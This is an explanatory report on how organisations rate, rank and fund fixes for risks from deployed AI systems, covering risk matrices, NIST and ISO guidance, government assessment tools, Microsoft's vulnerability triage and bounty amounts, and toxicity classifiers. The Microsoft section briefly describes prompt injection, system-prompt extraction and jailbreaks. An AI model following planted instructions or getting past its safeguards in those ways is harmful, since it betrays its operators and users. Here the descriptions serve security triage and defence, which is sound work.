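# Scoring, Ranking and Funding the Reduction of Risks from Deployed AI Systems

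## What a risk score is made of

Organisations that run AI systems usually know of more problems than they have the people and money to fix. For example, a chatbot might insult customers, a recommendation system might promote violent videos, or a coding assistant might have a security hole. To decide what to work on first, organisations sort the problems into levels, score them and rank them, mostly with methods borrowed from information security, engineering and general risk management. Government agencies, software companies and universities have published such schemes for AI.

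A small imaginary case shows the parts. A telephone company runs a customer-service chatbot that handles a million conversations a quarter, and its team knows of four problems:

- The chatbot insults the customer in about 500 conversations a quarter.
- It serves speakers of one regional dialect badly. They account for 40,000 conversations, and it fails to solve 30% of their problems against 15% of everyone else's, which makes 6,000 extra failures.
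- A certain sequence of requests makes it show another user's address and payment history. The company's own testers found the flaw, and no customer seems to have. The team puts the chance that somebody exploits it this quarter at 5%, and thinks that an attacker would get the records of 20,000 people.
- About 150 customers a quarter tell the chatbot that they are desperate, mostly over debts. Six of them get advice that could make things worse.

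The team can fix two of these before the quarter ends.

*Harm* means damage to people, property, rights or institutions that an AI system causes or helps to cause. The dialect problem is already causing harm, but the data flaw has not caused any so far. *Severity* is how bad a harm is if it happens, whatever its likelihood. *Likelihood* is the probability that a harm happens in a stated period, or how often it happens. Bad advice to a desperate customer occurs in six conversations out of a million, yet the chance of at least one case this quarter is above 99%. One colleague could therefore correctly rate its likelihood "very low" for a single conversation, and another "almost certain" for the quarter.

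*Prevalence* is the share of all uses, users or views in which a problem appears. Insults have a prevalence of 0.05%. The extra failures for dialect speakers affect 0.6% of all conversations, but 15% of conversations with dialect speakers. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says measurement works best when it allows for harms that affect groups differently and for people who are harmed without using the system themselves. For example, the customer whose address leaks may never have used the chatbot.

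A *severity level* is one of a few ordered classes, such as low, medium, high and critical. A *risk score* is a number that combines severity with likelihood or other factors. Suppose the team numbers its severity levels from 1 to 4, does the same for likelihood, and multiplies. The result depends on whether the team judges likelihood per conversation or per quarter:

| Problem | Severity level | Likelihood level, per conversation | Score | Likelihood level, per quarter | Score |
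|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 (low) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Worse answers in one dialect | 2 (medium) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Data leak | 3 (high) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Bad advice in distress | 4 (critical) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

For the same chatbot, bad advice scores half as much as the dialect problem on one reading and twice as much on the other.

*Expected harm* is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its size, in a real unit. The leak has a 5% chance each quarter of exposing 20,000 people's records, so its expected harm is 1,000 people's records a quarter. If one in fifty of the badly advised customers is seriously injured, the expected harm is 0.12 injuries a quarter, or roughly one every two years. Unlike a score of 6 or 16, these figures are meaningful on their own. But they are in different units, so comparing them requires someone to decide how many leaked records are as bad as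 one injury.

Companies commonly use money for that. In October 2026 NIST released a draft guide to technology risk, including AI risk, for public comment. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes the guide as helping organisations express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against the rest of the business. A company can estimate how much a leaked address will cost it, but valuing an injury requires a moral judgement, and the hours that dialect speakers lose show up in the company's accounts only if those speakers leave or complain.

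### Orders and amounts

The severity levels in the table form an *ordinal scale*: they give an order but no distances. Critical is worse than high, and nobody has said by how much. The number of records exposed is on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero and on which 20,000 is twice 10,000. Adding and multiplying make sense for records. For levels they have no fixed meaning, because the digits are only labels. The team could have numbered its severity levels 1, 2, 10 and 50 without going back on any judgement it had made. Counted per quarter, the leak would then score 20 and overtake the dialect problem at 8. (Risk tables have other mathematical faults besides this one.)

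*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a score that also multiplies severity by likelihood. It rates benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. The paper lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and 196 measures against them. Each failure has a starting likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, in four bands from "marginally degraded" (below 0.25) to "catastrophic". Each measure that a benchmark's makers have adopted lowers the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed.

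One of the failures, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Refusing to run tests on demand cuts the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3, so the risk drops from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The benchmark gains the difference, 0.56 points, which the paper rounds to 0.6.

That sum is sound only if a failure at 0.8 is twice as bad as one at 0.4, and verbal bands such as minor, moderate and significant reductions in quality cannot establish that. McGregor and colleagues say they estimated the values by expert judgement and expect to revise them. The exact numbers hardly matter when their work is used as a list of things for a benchmark's makers to fix, but small differences between two benchmarks' total scores deserve much less trust.

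### Rating, ranking, limits and resources

The term "risk scoring" often covers four separate jobs. Rating gives each problem a level or a score. Ranking puts the problems in order. Setting a limit means deciding how much risk the organisation will accept. Allocating resources means deciding who works on what, for how long and with how much money.

Suppose the telephone company's board decides that the chatbot must not run while it can show one customer's data to another. That limit would apply even if the leak ranked last. The company could meet it without using one of the team's two fixes, by cutting the chatbot off from customer accounts until next quarter and accepting a less useful service. A problem can also rank first and still be within what the company is willing to accept, because some problem ranks first even when all of them are acceptable.

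Allocating a budget requires knowing how much work it would take to reduce each problem, which no rating contains. Closing half of the dialect gap might take four people the whole quarter, while one person could stop nearly all the insults with a filter in a week. So even a perfect ranking of the four problems would not determine how to divide the budget.

Some schemes use a single label for both the rating and the limit. Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen of them. At the time, "high" in Meta's framework meant that the company would not release the model. In OpenAI's it meant that the company had to add safeguards and security controls, and in Microsoft's that the model needed further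 review and mitigation. NVIDIA scored models from 1 to 5, with a 4 requiring sign-off from a business unit leader and a 5 from an independent committee.

The advantage of the merger is that everybody knows beforehand what a rating will trigger. But it also means that "high" has different meanings at different companies, and a rater may hesitate to assign the next level up if they know it would stop a product launch. Bengio and colleagues add that these frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. This may be partly due to a lack of data, since they also report a shortage of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks.

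### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two general guides cover all four jobs, and neither prescribes a formula.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but does not specify how to combine the two. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To map risks, an organisation records its own risk tolerance and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside comments. To measure them, it may use numbers, words or both. It starts with the most significant risks and documents any it cannot or will not measure. To manage them, it decides what to treat first according to "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods".

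That last phrase is the core of the requirement, but it is so broad that a company that always fixes its worst problem first and one that always starts with the cheapest to fix could both claim to have followed it. Elsewhere in the text, NIST wants organisations to document their residual risk, which it defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but one "high" and two "lows" can't be added together.

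NIST explicitly declines to say how much risk is acceptable, leaving that to each organisation, its sector and the law. It does say that development and deployment should stop if severe harms are occurring, serious harms are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation has the risks sufficiently under control. The telephone company's team would have to debate whether giving bad advice to desperate people six times a quarter meets any of those conditions.

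The 2023 text is still the finished version, but NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December under the name SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. The draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories, and organisations that use the old version will not have to change much, according to gHale's *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (2026). Comments are open until 8 February 2027. The revision stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to a note now at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions concern which harms and values the framework names, not how it ranks risks.

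The other guide, ISO 31000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and covers risk of any kind in any organisation. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) describes risk in terms of possible events, their consequences and their likelihood, and lets an organisation state the last two in words or figures. It has separate clauses for defining risk criteria, analysing risks, evaluating them and choosing treatments, a division similar to the four jobs above. It tells top management to provide people, skills, tools and training for managing risk, and to consider the constraints on existing resources. It consists of guidelines, so nobody can be certified against it. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition as current in 2023 but has since marked it for revision, and a third edition is now a committee draft.

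The two guides define risk differently, and the difference changes scores. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, society and the environment, whatever the organisation's objectives are. Under ISO's definition, the telephone company could rate the dialect problem near zero if it affected none of the company's objectives, or high if the company had adopted equal service as an objective. The severity rating therefore depends on objectives the company chose before it began scoring.

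### Three questions to put to any score

Raters first need to establish what they are rating. The chatbot's four problems differ in kind. The leak is a flaw in software, an insult is a single output, the dialect gap is a pattern that shows up only across thousands of conversations, and bad advice matters because of what a person does afterwards. A scheme designed for one of these will fit the others badly or leave them out.

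A risk score also depends on who assigns the ratings. NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system, and it warns that measures of risk can be oversimplified or gamed. Even honest raters disagree. When five of BenchRisk's creators separately scored BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, they were unanimous on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. McGregor and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to reviewers' mistakes and matters of opinion. The five raters had written the definitions together, so a company that gives a severity scale to staff in several departments should probably expect less agreement.

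How precise a rating needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A rough level is enough to set the order in which engineers read bug reports, because a mistake delays the work by only a few days. To decide whether to switch the chatbot off, or whether to move half a million dollars from the security team to the people working on dialects, the company needs to know how large each harm is and how much of it the money would remove.

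## Likelihood-by-severity tables in government AI assessments

A risk table, or risk matrix, has a row for each likelihood level, a column for each severity level and a rating in every cell. Australian officials use one to assess planned uses of AI. The UK government also asks its teams to judge likelihood and severity, but has them multiply the two levels.

### The Australian tool

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) is for Australian federal government staff. The agency requires an assessment if, among other things, the AI could do more than insignificant harm, materially influence administrative decisions or deal with the public without human review. Government bodies have until 15 December 2026 to comply.

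An "assessing officer" rates eight risks: worse access to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, general harm, privacy problems, two kinds of security problem and damage to the government's reputation. To rate each risk as it would be before any new safeguards, the officer chooses one of five severity levels, which the tool calls consequence levels, then a likelihood level, and looks up the pair in the table.

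If a government body planned to use a chatbot that served dialect speakers as badly as the telephone company's does, the officer would find the severity levels for discrimination in the DTA's *Appendix*. Discrimination is minor if "limited instances of unfair discrimination occur, affecting a small number of individuals", moderate if it leads to "noticeable harm to certain individuals, communities, or groups", major if it causes "major, tangible harm to individuals and multiple communities or groups", and severe if it causes "severe harm across a broad spectrum of the population".

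A rating of "minor" seems too low for six thousand extra failures a quarter. "Moderate" seems about right if most of these people can phone a person instead, but "major" might be fairer if they miss a payment because of the failure. The tool's separate row on access to services points to "moderate", which includes "considerable access challenges for a modest number of users", but two careful officers could easily disagree on the rating.

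The definitions are part of the problem because they combine on one scale how badly each person is hurt, how many people are hurt and how the public reacts. The definition of severe discrimination, for example, includes public outrage and potential legal action. If a system wrongly cut off disability payments to a dozen people, the number of victims would suggest a "minor" rating, but the harm to each would suggest a much higher one. Frequency can also be counted twice, because "limited instances" lowers the severity level and the officer then rates likelihood separately.

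The DTA's *Risk consequence rating advice*, from a 2024 draft of the tool, divides likelihood into five bands: rare (below 5%), unlikely (5–30%), possible (31–60%), likely (61–90%) and almost certain (91% and above). The only period it mentions is "the foreseeable future", so officers can still disagree over whether to judge likelihood per conversation or per quarter.

The DTA's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, part of its 2024 policy, turns each pair of levels into a low (L), medium (M) or high (H) rating:

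| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | M | M | H | H | H |
| Likely | M | M | M | H | H |
| Possible | L | M | M | H | H |
| Unlikely | L | L | M | M | H |
| Rare | L | L | L | M | M |

The dialect problem is almost certain to occur, so it is rated high if the officer considers its severity moderate and medium if the officer considers it minor. Under the DTA's *Inherent risk assessment*, an officer in doubt should choose the higher rating. The project's overall rating is the highest of its eight ratings, so a project with one high and seven lows gets the same rating as one with eight highs.

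Under the DTA's *Threshold assessment outcome*, the officer can recommend ending the assessment if all eight ratings are low. If any rating is medium or high, the officer must carry out a full assessment, change the project until the risk is low, or drop it. Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*, a board or senior executive must also oversee any project with a high rating, and a government body that goes ahead with one must tell the DTA and review the system at least once a year. For a medium rating, the body only has to consider oversight by a board or senior executive.

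The table therefore determines how much scrutiny a project gets, and has no direct effect on anyone's budget. Rating a risk too high creates some extra paperwork and takes up executives' time, but rating it too low is more dangerous because the assessment may stop before anyone looks closely.

### The UK toolkit

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) came out in September. A team gives each risk a likelihood and an impact (its word for severity) from 1 to 5, and the risk score is the product. The toolkit has levels for about two dozen kinds of impact, including service outages, staff turnover, complaints and press coverage. Three of them appear here beside the likelihood bands:

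| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss | Cost to citizens | Equity and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 | No change |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | £1,000–£5,000 | Slight negative impact |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | £5,000–£20,000 | Noticeable negative impact |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | £20,000–£100,000 | Significant negative impact |
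| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 | Severe negative impact |

The money columns are much easier to apply than the Australian definitions, although the toolkit does not specify whether the cost to citizens is per person or in total. The fairness column distinguishes its levels only by stronger adjectives. The toolkit counts fairness among the impacts that nobody can quantify, and advises teams to agree on a sensible score with experts and the people concerned.

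The rows also equate different kinds of harm. A severe loss of fairness counts the same as losing a little over £1 million, or as an outage of a little over 24 hours. A pound lost by citizens counts as much as ten pounds lost by the department. The toolkit gives no reasons for these equivalences, though they may be reasonable and teams can apply their own weights.

The team compares its risks with the department's "risk appetite", which senior leaders describe in words on a five-step scale from averse to eager. On fairness, an averse department would take on no project that might discriminate unfairly, while an eager one would accept a high risk of discrimination for exceptional benefits. The team then avoids the risk, limits it, transfers it to someone else or accepts it. No particular score triggers a response, and the toolkit does not translate the five appetites into scores, so two equally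 cautious departments could set their highest acceptable scores at 6 and 12.

The UK's Government Digital Service also encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks, partly to help it decide where research into causes and remedies would help most. Using the logs this way is closer to allocating resources than anything in the Australian tool, so it matters more that the scores rank risks correctly.

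### When the table gets the order wrong

Often they will not. Suppose that likelihood level 2 means 1–10% a year and level 3 means 10–50%, while severity level 3 means a loss of $100,000 to $1 million and level 4 a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Two risks lie close to the borders:

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% (level 2) | $9 million (level 4) | 8 | $810,000 |
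| B | 11% (level 3) | $900,000 (level 3) | 9 | $99,000 |

B ranks above A, although A's expected harm is eight times as large. This is a *rank reversal*, in which a smaller risk ranks above a larger one because of how the score is built. The example also shows *range compression*, the loss of information when very different risks receive the same level or nearly the same score. The cell that contains A (likelihood 2, severity 4) covers risks from a 1% chance of losing $1 million to a 10% chance of losing $10 million, so expected harms of $10,000 and $1 million both score 8.

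The UK bands have the same problem. A 19% chance of losing £900,000 (an expected harm of £171,000) scores 8, while a 21% chance of losing £60,000 (£12,600) scores 9. The problem is worse at the extremes because the top impact level has no upper limit. A 4% chance of losing £100 million (an expected harm of £4 million) scores 5, the same as a 90% chance of losing £5,000 (£4,500).

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how far better design could cure such errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, goes through the argument. Cox proposed three conditions that a table should meet if its ratings are to agree with expected harm:

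- *Weak consistency*: every risk with the top rating has a larger expected harm than every risk with the bottom rating.
- *Betweenness*: when likelihood and severity rise together, the rating cannot jump from bottom to top without passing through a rating in between.
- *Consistent colouring*: risks with the same expected harm get the same rating. No table can achieve this everywhere, so Cox demanded it only for the top and bottom ratings.

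These requirements are hard to meet because of the shape of a table's cells. A 10% chance of losing $1 million, a 20% chance of losing $500,000 and a 50% chance of losing $200,000 all have the same expected harm. On a chart with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, risks with equal expected harm form a falling curve, but the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. If a low cell shared a border with a high cell, some curve would cut through both. A risk just above the curve in the low cell would then be larger than a risk just below it in the high cell, which breaks weak consistency. Low and high cells therefore cannot share a border, so any acceptable table needs at least three ratings. The bottom row cannot contain a high cell either, because likelihood there goes down to zero, and so does expected harm.

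Cox proved that if a table meets the three conditions, every cell in the leftmost column and the bottom row must have the lowest rating, and no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom can have the highest. This leaves only one permissible pattern for a three-by-three or four-by-four table with three ratings.

Australia's 2024 table breaks both rules, so it cannot meet all three conditions. It rates insignificant harms as medium if they are likely or almost certain, and rare harms as medium if they are major or severe. It rates unlikely but severe harms as high.

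How much this matters depends on the size of the severity levels, which the DTA defines in words. If each level were ten times the one before, insignificant might end at $10,000 and severe start at $10 million. With the draft's likelihood bands, the largest expected loss rated low would then be just under $50,000 (a 5% chance of losing $1 million), and the smallest rated high would be $91,000 (a 91% chance of losing $100,000). Every high would exceed every low, so the table would meet the first condition. If the levels instead went up in equal steps of $2 million, an expected loss as large as $1.2 million could be rated low, while one as small as $400,000 could be rated high.

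Widening steps like these, often called logarithmic bands, reduce the errors but help little in the middle of the table. Even with tenfold steps, a medium rating would include both a 95% chance of losing $1,000 and a 4% chance of losing $1 billion.

Designers often get the pattern wrong. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that used risk tables and found inconsistent colouring in most of them, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. They also observed that there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges, and that many practitioners take them from their company's best-practice documents.

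Cox estimated that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, a table can do worse than chance. For example, a table might have two levels each for likelihood and severity, divided at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1. It rates a hazard low if both values are under 0.5 and medium if one of them is over. If the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, every medium hazard has a lower expected harm (likelihood times severity) than every low one. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.035, while one with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected harm of 0.14.

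Real hazards rarely match this pattern exactly, but many roughly follow it. The telephone company's chatbot is one example, since its insults are frequent but mild, and a data leak is unlikely but would be serious.

People usually know neither the likelihood nor the size of a harm, but the discussion so far assumes they know both and lose information only by sorting them into levels. Cox pointed out that nobody can objectively assign a severity level to an uncertain consequence. For example, an attacker might copy 50 customers' records or 20,000, and the level could depend on whether the officer thinks of the average case or the worst one.

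### Multiplying the levels

The Australian table also suffers from range compression, although the table involves no arithmetic. Multiplying levels adds a separate error, because the levels are ordinal. AIVSS, a scoring system for security flaws in AI agents, warns its users about ordinal scores.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that reversing the direction of the scale can change how risks rank. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, risk A scores 2 × 4 = 8 and risk B scores 3 × 3 = 9, so B comes first. If 1 is worst, the same risks score 4 × 2 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, but the lower score is now the more urgent one, so A comes first.

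If each level on both scales were ten times the one before, the levels should be added, because this would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying likelihood and severity. Likelihood and severity levels of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 would all cover the same range of expected harms, and all add up to 6. Multiplied, they give 5, 8 and 9. Multiplying the levels therefore ranks middling risks above rare catastrophes, which probably few of the people who use it intend.

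Adding the likelihood and severity scores would still leave some errors. A risk could be up to ten times as large as one that scores a point higher, though never larger than one that scores two points higher. Adding also would not work with the UK's current bands. The financial loss levels grow four- or fivefold at each step, but the lowest likelihood level includes everything from 5% down to zero.

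### The case for keeping the tables

People who use risk tables know most of these objections. Talbot (2018) grants that tables can mislead in the hands of inexperienced or biased people, but defends them as a way to keep a workshop on track and get timely results. Talbot adds that the discussion a table provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is plausible for the Australian tool, because an officer filling in the row on discrimination must at least ask who might be treated worse. The DTA also advises officers to consider the views of marginalised groups when filling it in.

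More specific definitions would also help. In a comment on Eight to Late's post, Glen Alleman described a crewed spaceflight programme that defines all five levels in engineering terms for each class of risk, such as the propulsion system. A government could similarly define levels for discrimination, for instance by setting bands for the gap in error rates between groups.

Cox advised that the tables "should be used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and did not call for abolishing them either. Cox also noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

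From September to November 2024, 21 government bodies tested a draft of the AI assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). They reported 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the first stage with low ratings and two produced high ratings, according to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*. In a survey with 23 responses, about two-thirds of respondents said the tool had helped identify risks that existing processes would have missed, and 41% said the assessment had led to changes in the project.

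Those figures are encouraging for the assessment as a whole, but they do not show that the table was responsible, because the officers also answered a long list of questions and had written guidance. Nobody compared their decisions with those of similar teams without a table, and the DTA studied how easy the process was to complete, not whether the ratings were right.

The rating step was also where people struggled most. In the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging part, and it drew more comments than any other section. The DTA suspected that some officers knew too little about AI's particular risks and so may have underrated projects that should have gone on to a full assessment, which would be more dangerous than rating projects too high.

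The DTA responded by simplifying the task. Under the draft, officers had to rate each risk after allowing for their planned safeguards, which meant judging the safeguards too. In the current version, they rate the risk without those safeguards. The DTA also planned to make the criteria more objective, but the current definitions of the five levels of discrimination are identical to the draft's.

New South Wales is trying to make its AI risk assessments depend less on officials' judgement. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the state has released a spreadsheet to support an assessment process that "automatically" determines how much oversight a project needs. The same answers should then always lead to the same oversight, but officials who disagree about how badly a chatbot treats dialect speakers may still enter different answers.

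## Microsoft: severity ratings for security flaws, none for toxic or biased output

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* sets out four severity levels for security flaws in the company's AI products, but none for toxic, dangerous or biased output. Microsoft's security staff use the document for *triage*, deciding which reported problems to handle first, later or not at all. Outside researchers can use it to see how Microsoft is likely to treat a report before they submit it.

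### How Microsoft rates a security flaw

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. Microsoft rates the flaw by what the attacker gains. It rates the flaw critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. It rates the flaw important, one level lower, if the user has to click on something first. The same two rules apply to slightly altered images or other inputs that trick a model into a wrong answer. Microsoft looks up the level in a table. It doesn't calculate a score from 0 to 10, as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does for software flaws.

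An attack could steal the same data whether or not it needs a click. The click requirement only makes success less likely, so Microsoft's severity levels partly reflect likelihood. Microsoft also takes ease of exploitation into account. Combining severity and likelihood is reasonable when a single label has to set the order of repairs, but a team that copied the label into a likelihood-by-severity table would count the effect of the click twice.

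Other flaws let an attacker work out hidden information from a model's answers. For these, the level depends on what the attacker learns and how confidential it is:

| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a certain record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Overall properties of the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
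| A sensitive detail missing from a known training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| Enough to copy the model | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft's companion classification for online services ranks the confidentiality of data by how much a leak would damage business. Data is highly confidential if a leak would do "significant business harm" to the company or its shareholders, partners or customers. This class includes payment data and customer data. Real-time location data is two classes lower, under "general", although a stalker might find a person's live location more useful than their card number. Microsoft may mean locations that nobody can tie to a person, but it does not say so.

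The table also doesn't account for the number of people affected. A flaw that reveals one customer's messages gets the same level as one that reveals 20,000 customers' messages.

Microsoft has changed some of these rules. The first version, from 2023, covered attempts to extract a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to a model. Microsoft no longer considers that a vulnerability. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the first version, also explained that attacks affecting only the attacker were out of scope. This excludes many *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If a user gets Microsoft's assistant Copilot to write a racist tirade and nobody else sees it, no other user's security is affected.

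### What a level is worth

Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing critical and important flaws. That promise includes no deadlines and no rule for deciding which of two critical flaws to fix first.

The levels also affect what Microsoft pays outside researchers for finding flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which the company last revised in October 2026, offers these amounts for a complete report:

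| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Inference manipulation (includes prompt injection) | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

An incomplete report earns a tenth as much as a complete one. A code injection rated important earns two and a half times as much as a prompt injection rated critical, so the payments reflect more than severity.

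Microsoft began paying bounties for moderate flaws only in February 2025. Its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) explains the change by noting that these flaws can also have significant security implications. But in early 2026, when Microsoft ran a month-long bounty event for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, it paid only for critical and important flaws.

Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports about harmful content. Researchers can file them under "AI derived harm", and Microsoft may thank them publicly, although the AI safety section of its *Acknowledgements* had only one entry in early 2025. Researchers who want to earn money will look for prompt injections instead, so Microsoft probably learns less from outside researchers about its content problems than about its security flaws.

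### Content is only in or out of scope

Microsoft lists 11 kinds of content problem, including hate speech, self-harm, election falsehoods, offensive language, unfair treatment and help with chemical or biological weapons. "At this stage", it classifies reports about them only as in scope or out of scope for investigation. To decide, it considers the depth of the model's answer, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the model. It concentrates on finished products rather than experimental ones. An in-scope report about offensive language therefore has the same published status as one about a usable recipe for nerve gas.

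Of the telephone company's four problems, only the data leak would get a severity rating, and it would probably be rated critical because it requires no action by the victim. The insults would count as inappropriate language, and the bad advice might come under self-harm. The dialect problem clearly belongs under fairness, which Microsoft defines to include "reduced quality of service for individuals based on demographic characteristics".

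This division goes back at least to Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), who wrote an AI supplement to Microsoft's triage rules. The research they built on covered accidental failures as well as attacks, but they limited the supplement to deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. Unfair treatment usually involves no attacker, so the supplement did not cover it.

### Azure's filter does grade content

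Companies that run AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, get a filter that sorts users' prompts and the models' answers into four severity levels. Microsoft defines the levels separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In shortened form, the definitions for two of these are:

| Level | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Violent terms in harmless contexts, such as hunting or history | Statistics, medicine, first aid |
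| Low | Violence in fiction, personal experiences, prejudiced opinions | Suicide in fiction, personal experiences, seeking professional help |
| Medium | Graphic violence, threats, instructions for attacking someone | Mocking victims, inciting or giving advice on self-harm |
| High | Terrorist propaganda, planning attacks | Instructions for suicide, glorifying it |

According to Microsoft's list of default policies, the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content in all four categories, in both prompts and answers. Customers can change the threshold, but one page of the documentation could mislead them by labelling the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". The low threshold is actually the most restrictive, because it blocks everything rated low or above.

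For some uses, Microsoft has a finer scale from 0 to 7, or a shortened one of 0, 2, 4 and 6, but these numbers are still ordinal.

The levels describe the text, not its effects. Microsoft lists advice on how to kill a stranger without getting caught as an example of medium violence and rates praise for terrorist killings as high, although the advice may be more likely to get somebody killed. Historical references to genocide can also count as medium even if the writer does not endorse it, so the default filter might block part of a history lesson.

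In the self-harm category, Microsoft's example of low severity is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and is asking for advice. A low rating makes sense for a filter, because blocking the message would leave the person without an answer, but it does not measure how much danger the person is in. If the telephone company's chatbot told a desperate customer to pay off one loan with another, the filter would probably rate that answer safe because the answer does not mention self-harm.

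### A classifier's confidence is something else again

People can also mistake a classifier's confidence for severity. Perspective, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives online comments a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is the probability that a reader will perceive the comment as toxic, according to a passage from Perspective's documentation that a user quoted on GitHub.

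A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore not three times as toxic as one that scores 0.3. Almost every reader would find "shut up, you idiot" rude, so it should score high. A polite post that gives a woman's address and the hours when she is home alone would probably score low, though it could do far more damage. Perspective's separate score for "severe toxicity" is also a probability.

The scores also change over time. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of research that rechecked some older results with a newer version of Perspective. The highest toxicity score to expect from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, when it continues a toxic text fell from 0.75 to 0.62. A company with a limit of 0.7 would have rejected the model using the older version and accepted the same model using the newer one.

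Perspective will run until 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and says it will not help users move to another one. Organisations that have set limits based on Perspective scores will need to work out new ones, since a score of 0.7 on another classifier may mean something quite different.

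### Why bias resists severity levels

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective once gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic. When "French man" replaced "Black woman", the probability was 3%. The first score alone looks like an ordinary mistake. Comparing the two suggests bias, but one pair of sentences cannot establish whether the cause was race, gender or the combination.

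Hiring illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen CVs, and two groups send 1,000 applications each. The system shortlists 600 people from group A (60%) and 450 from group B (45%), so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US hiring guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

The company would have to shortlist 30 more people from group B to meet the guideline, or 150 more to give both groups the same rate. But nobody could pick out those 150 from the 550 the system rejected. Each rejection may have a plausible reason, such as too little experience, so a reviewer who read them one by one might find nothing wrong.

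So there is no single output to rate for severity. The tools Microsoft gives developers for testing their systems have the same limit. Its "hate and unfairness" evaluator takes one query and one response, so it might catch a rejection letter that insults the applicant, but not a gap in shortlisting rates. Azure's filter has a "hate and fairness" category, but it covers language that attacks or demeans people, not unequal treatment.

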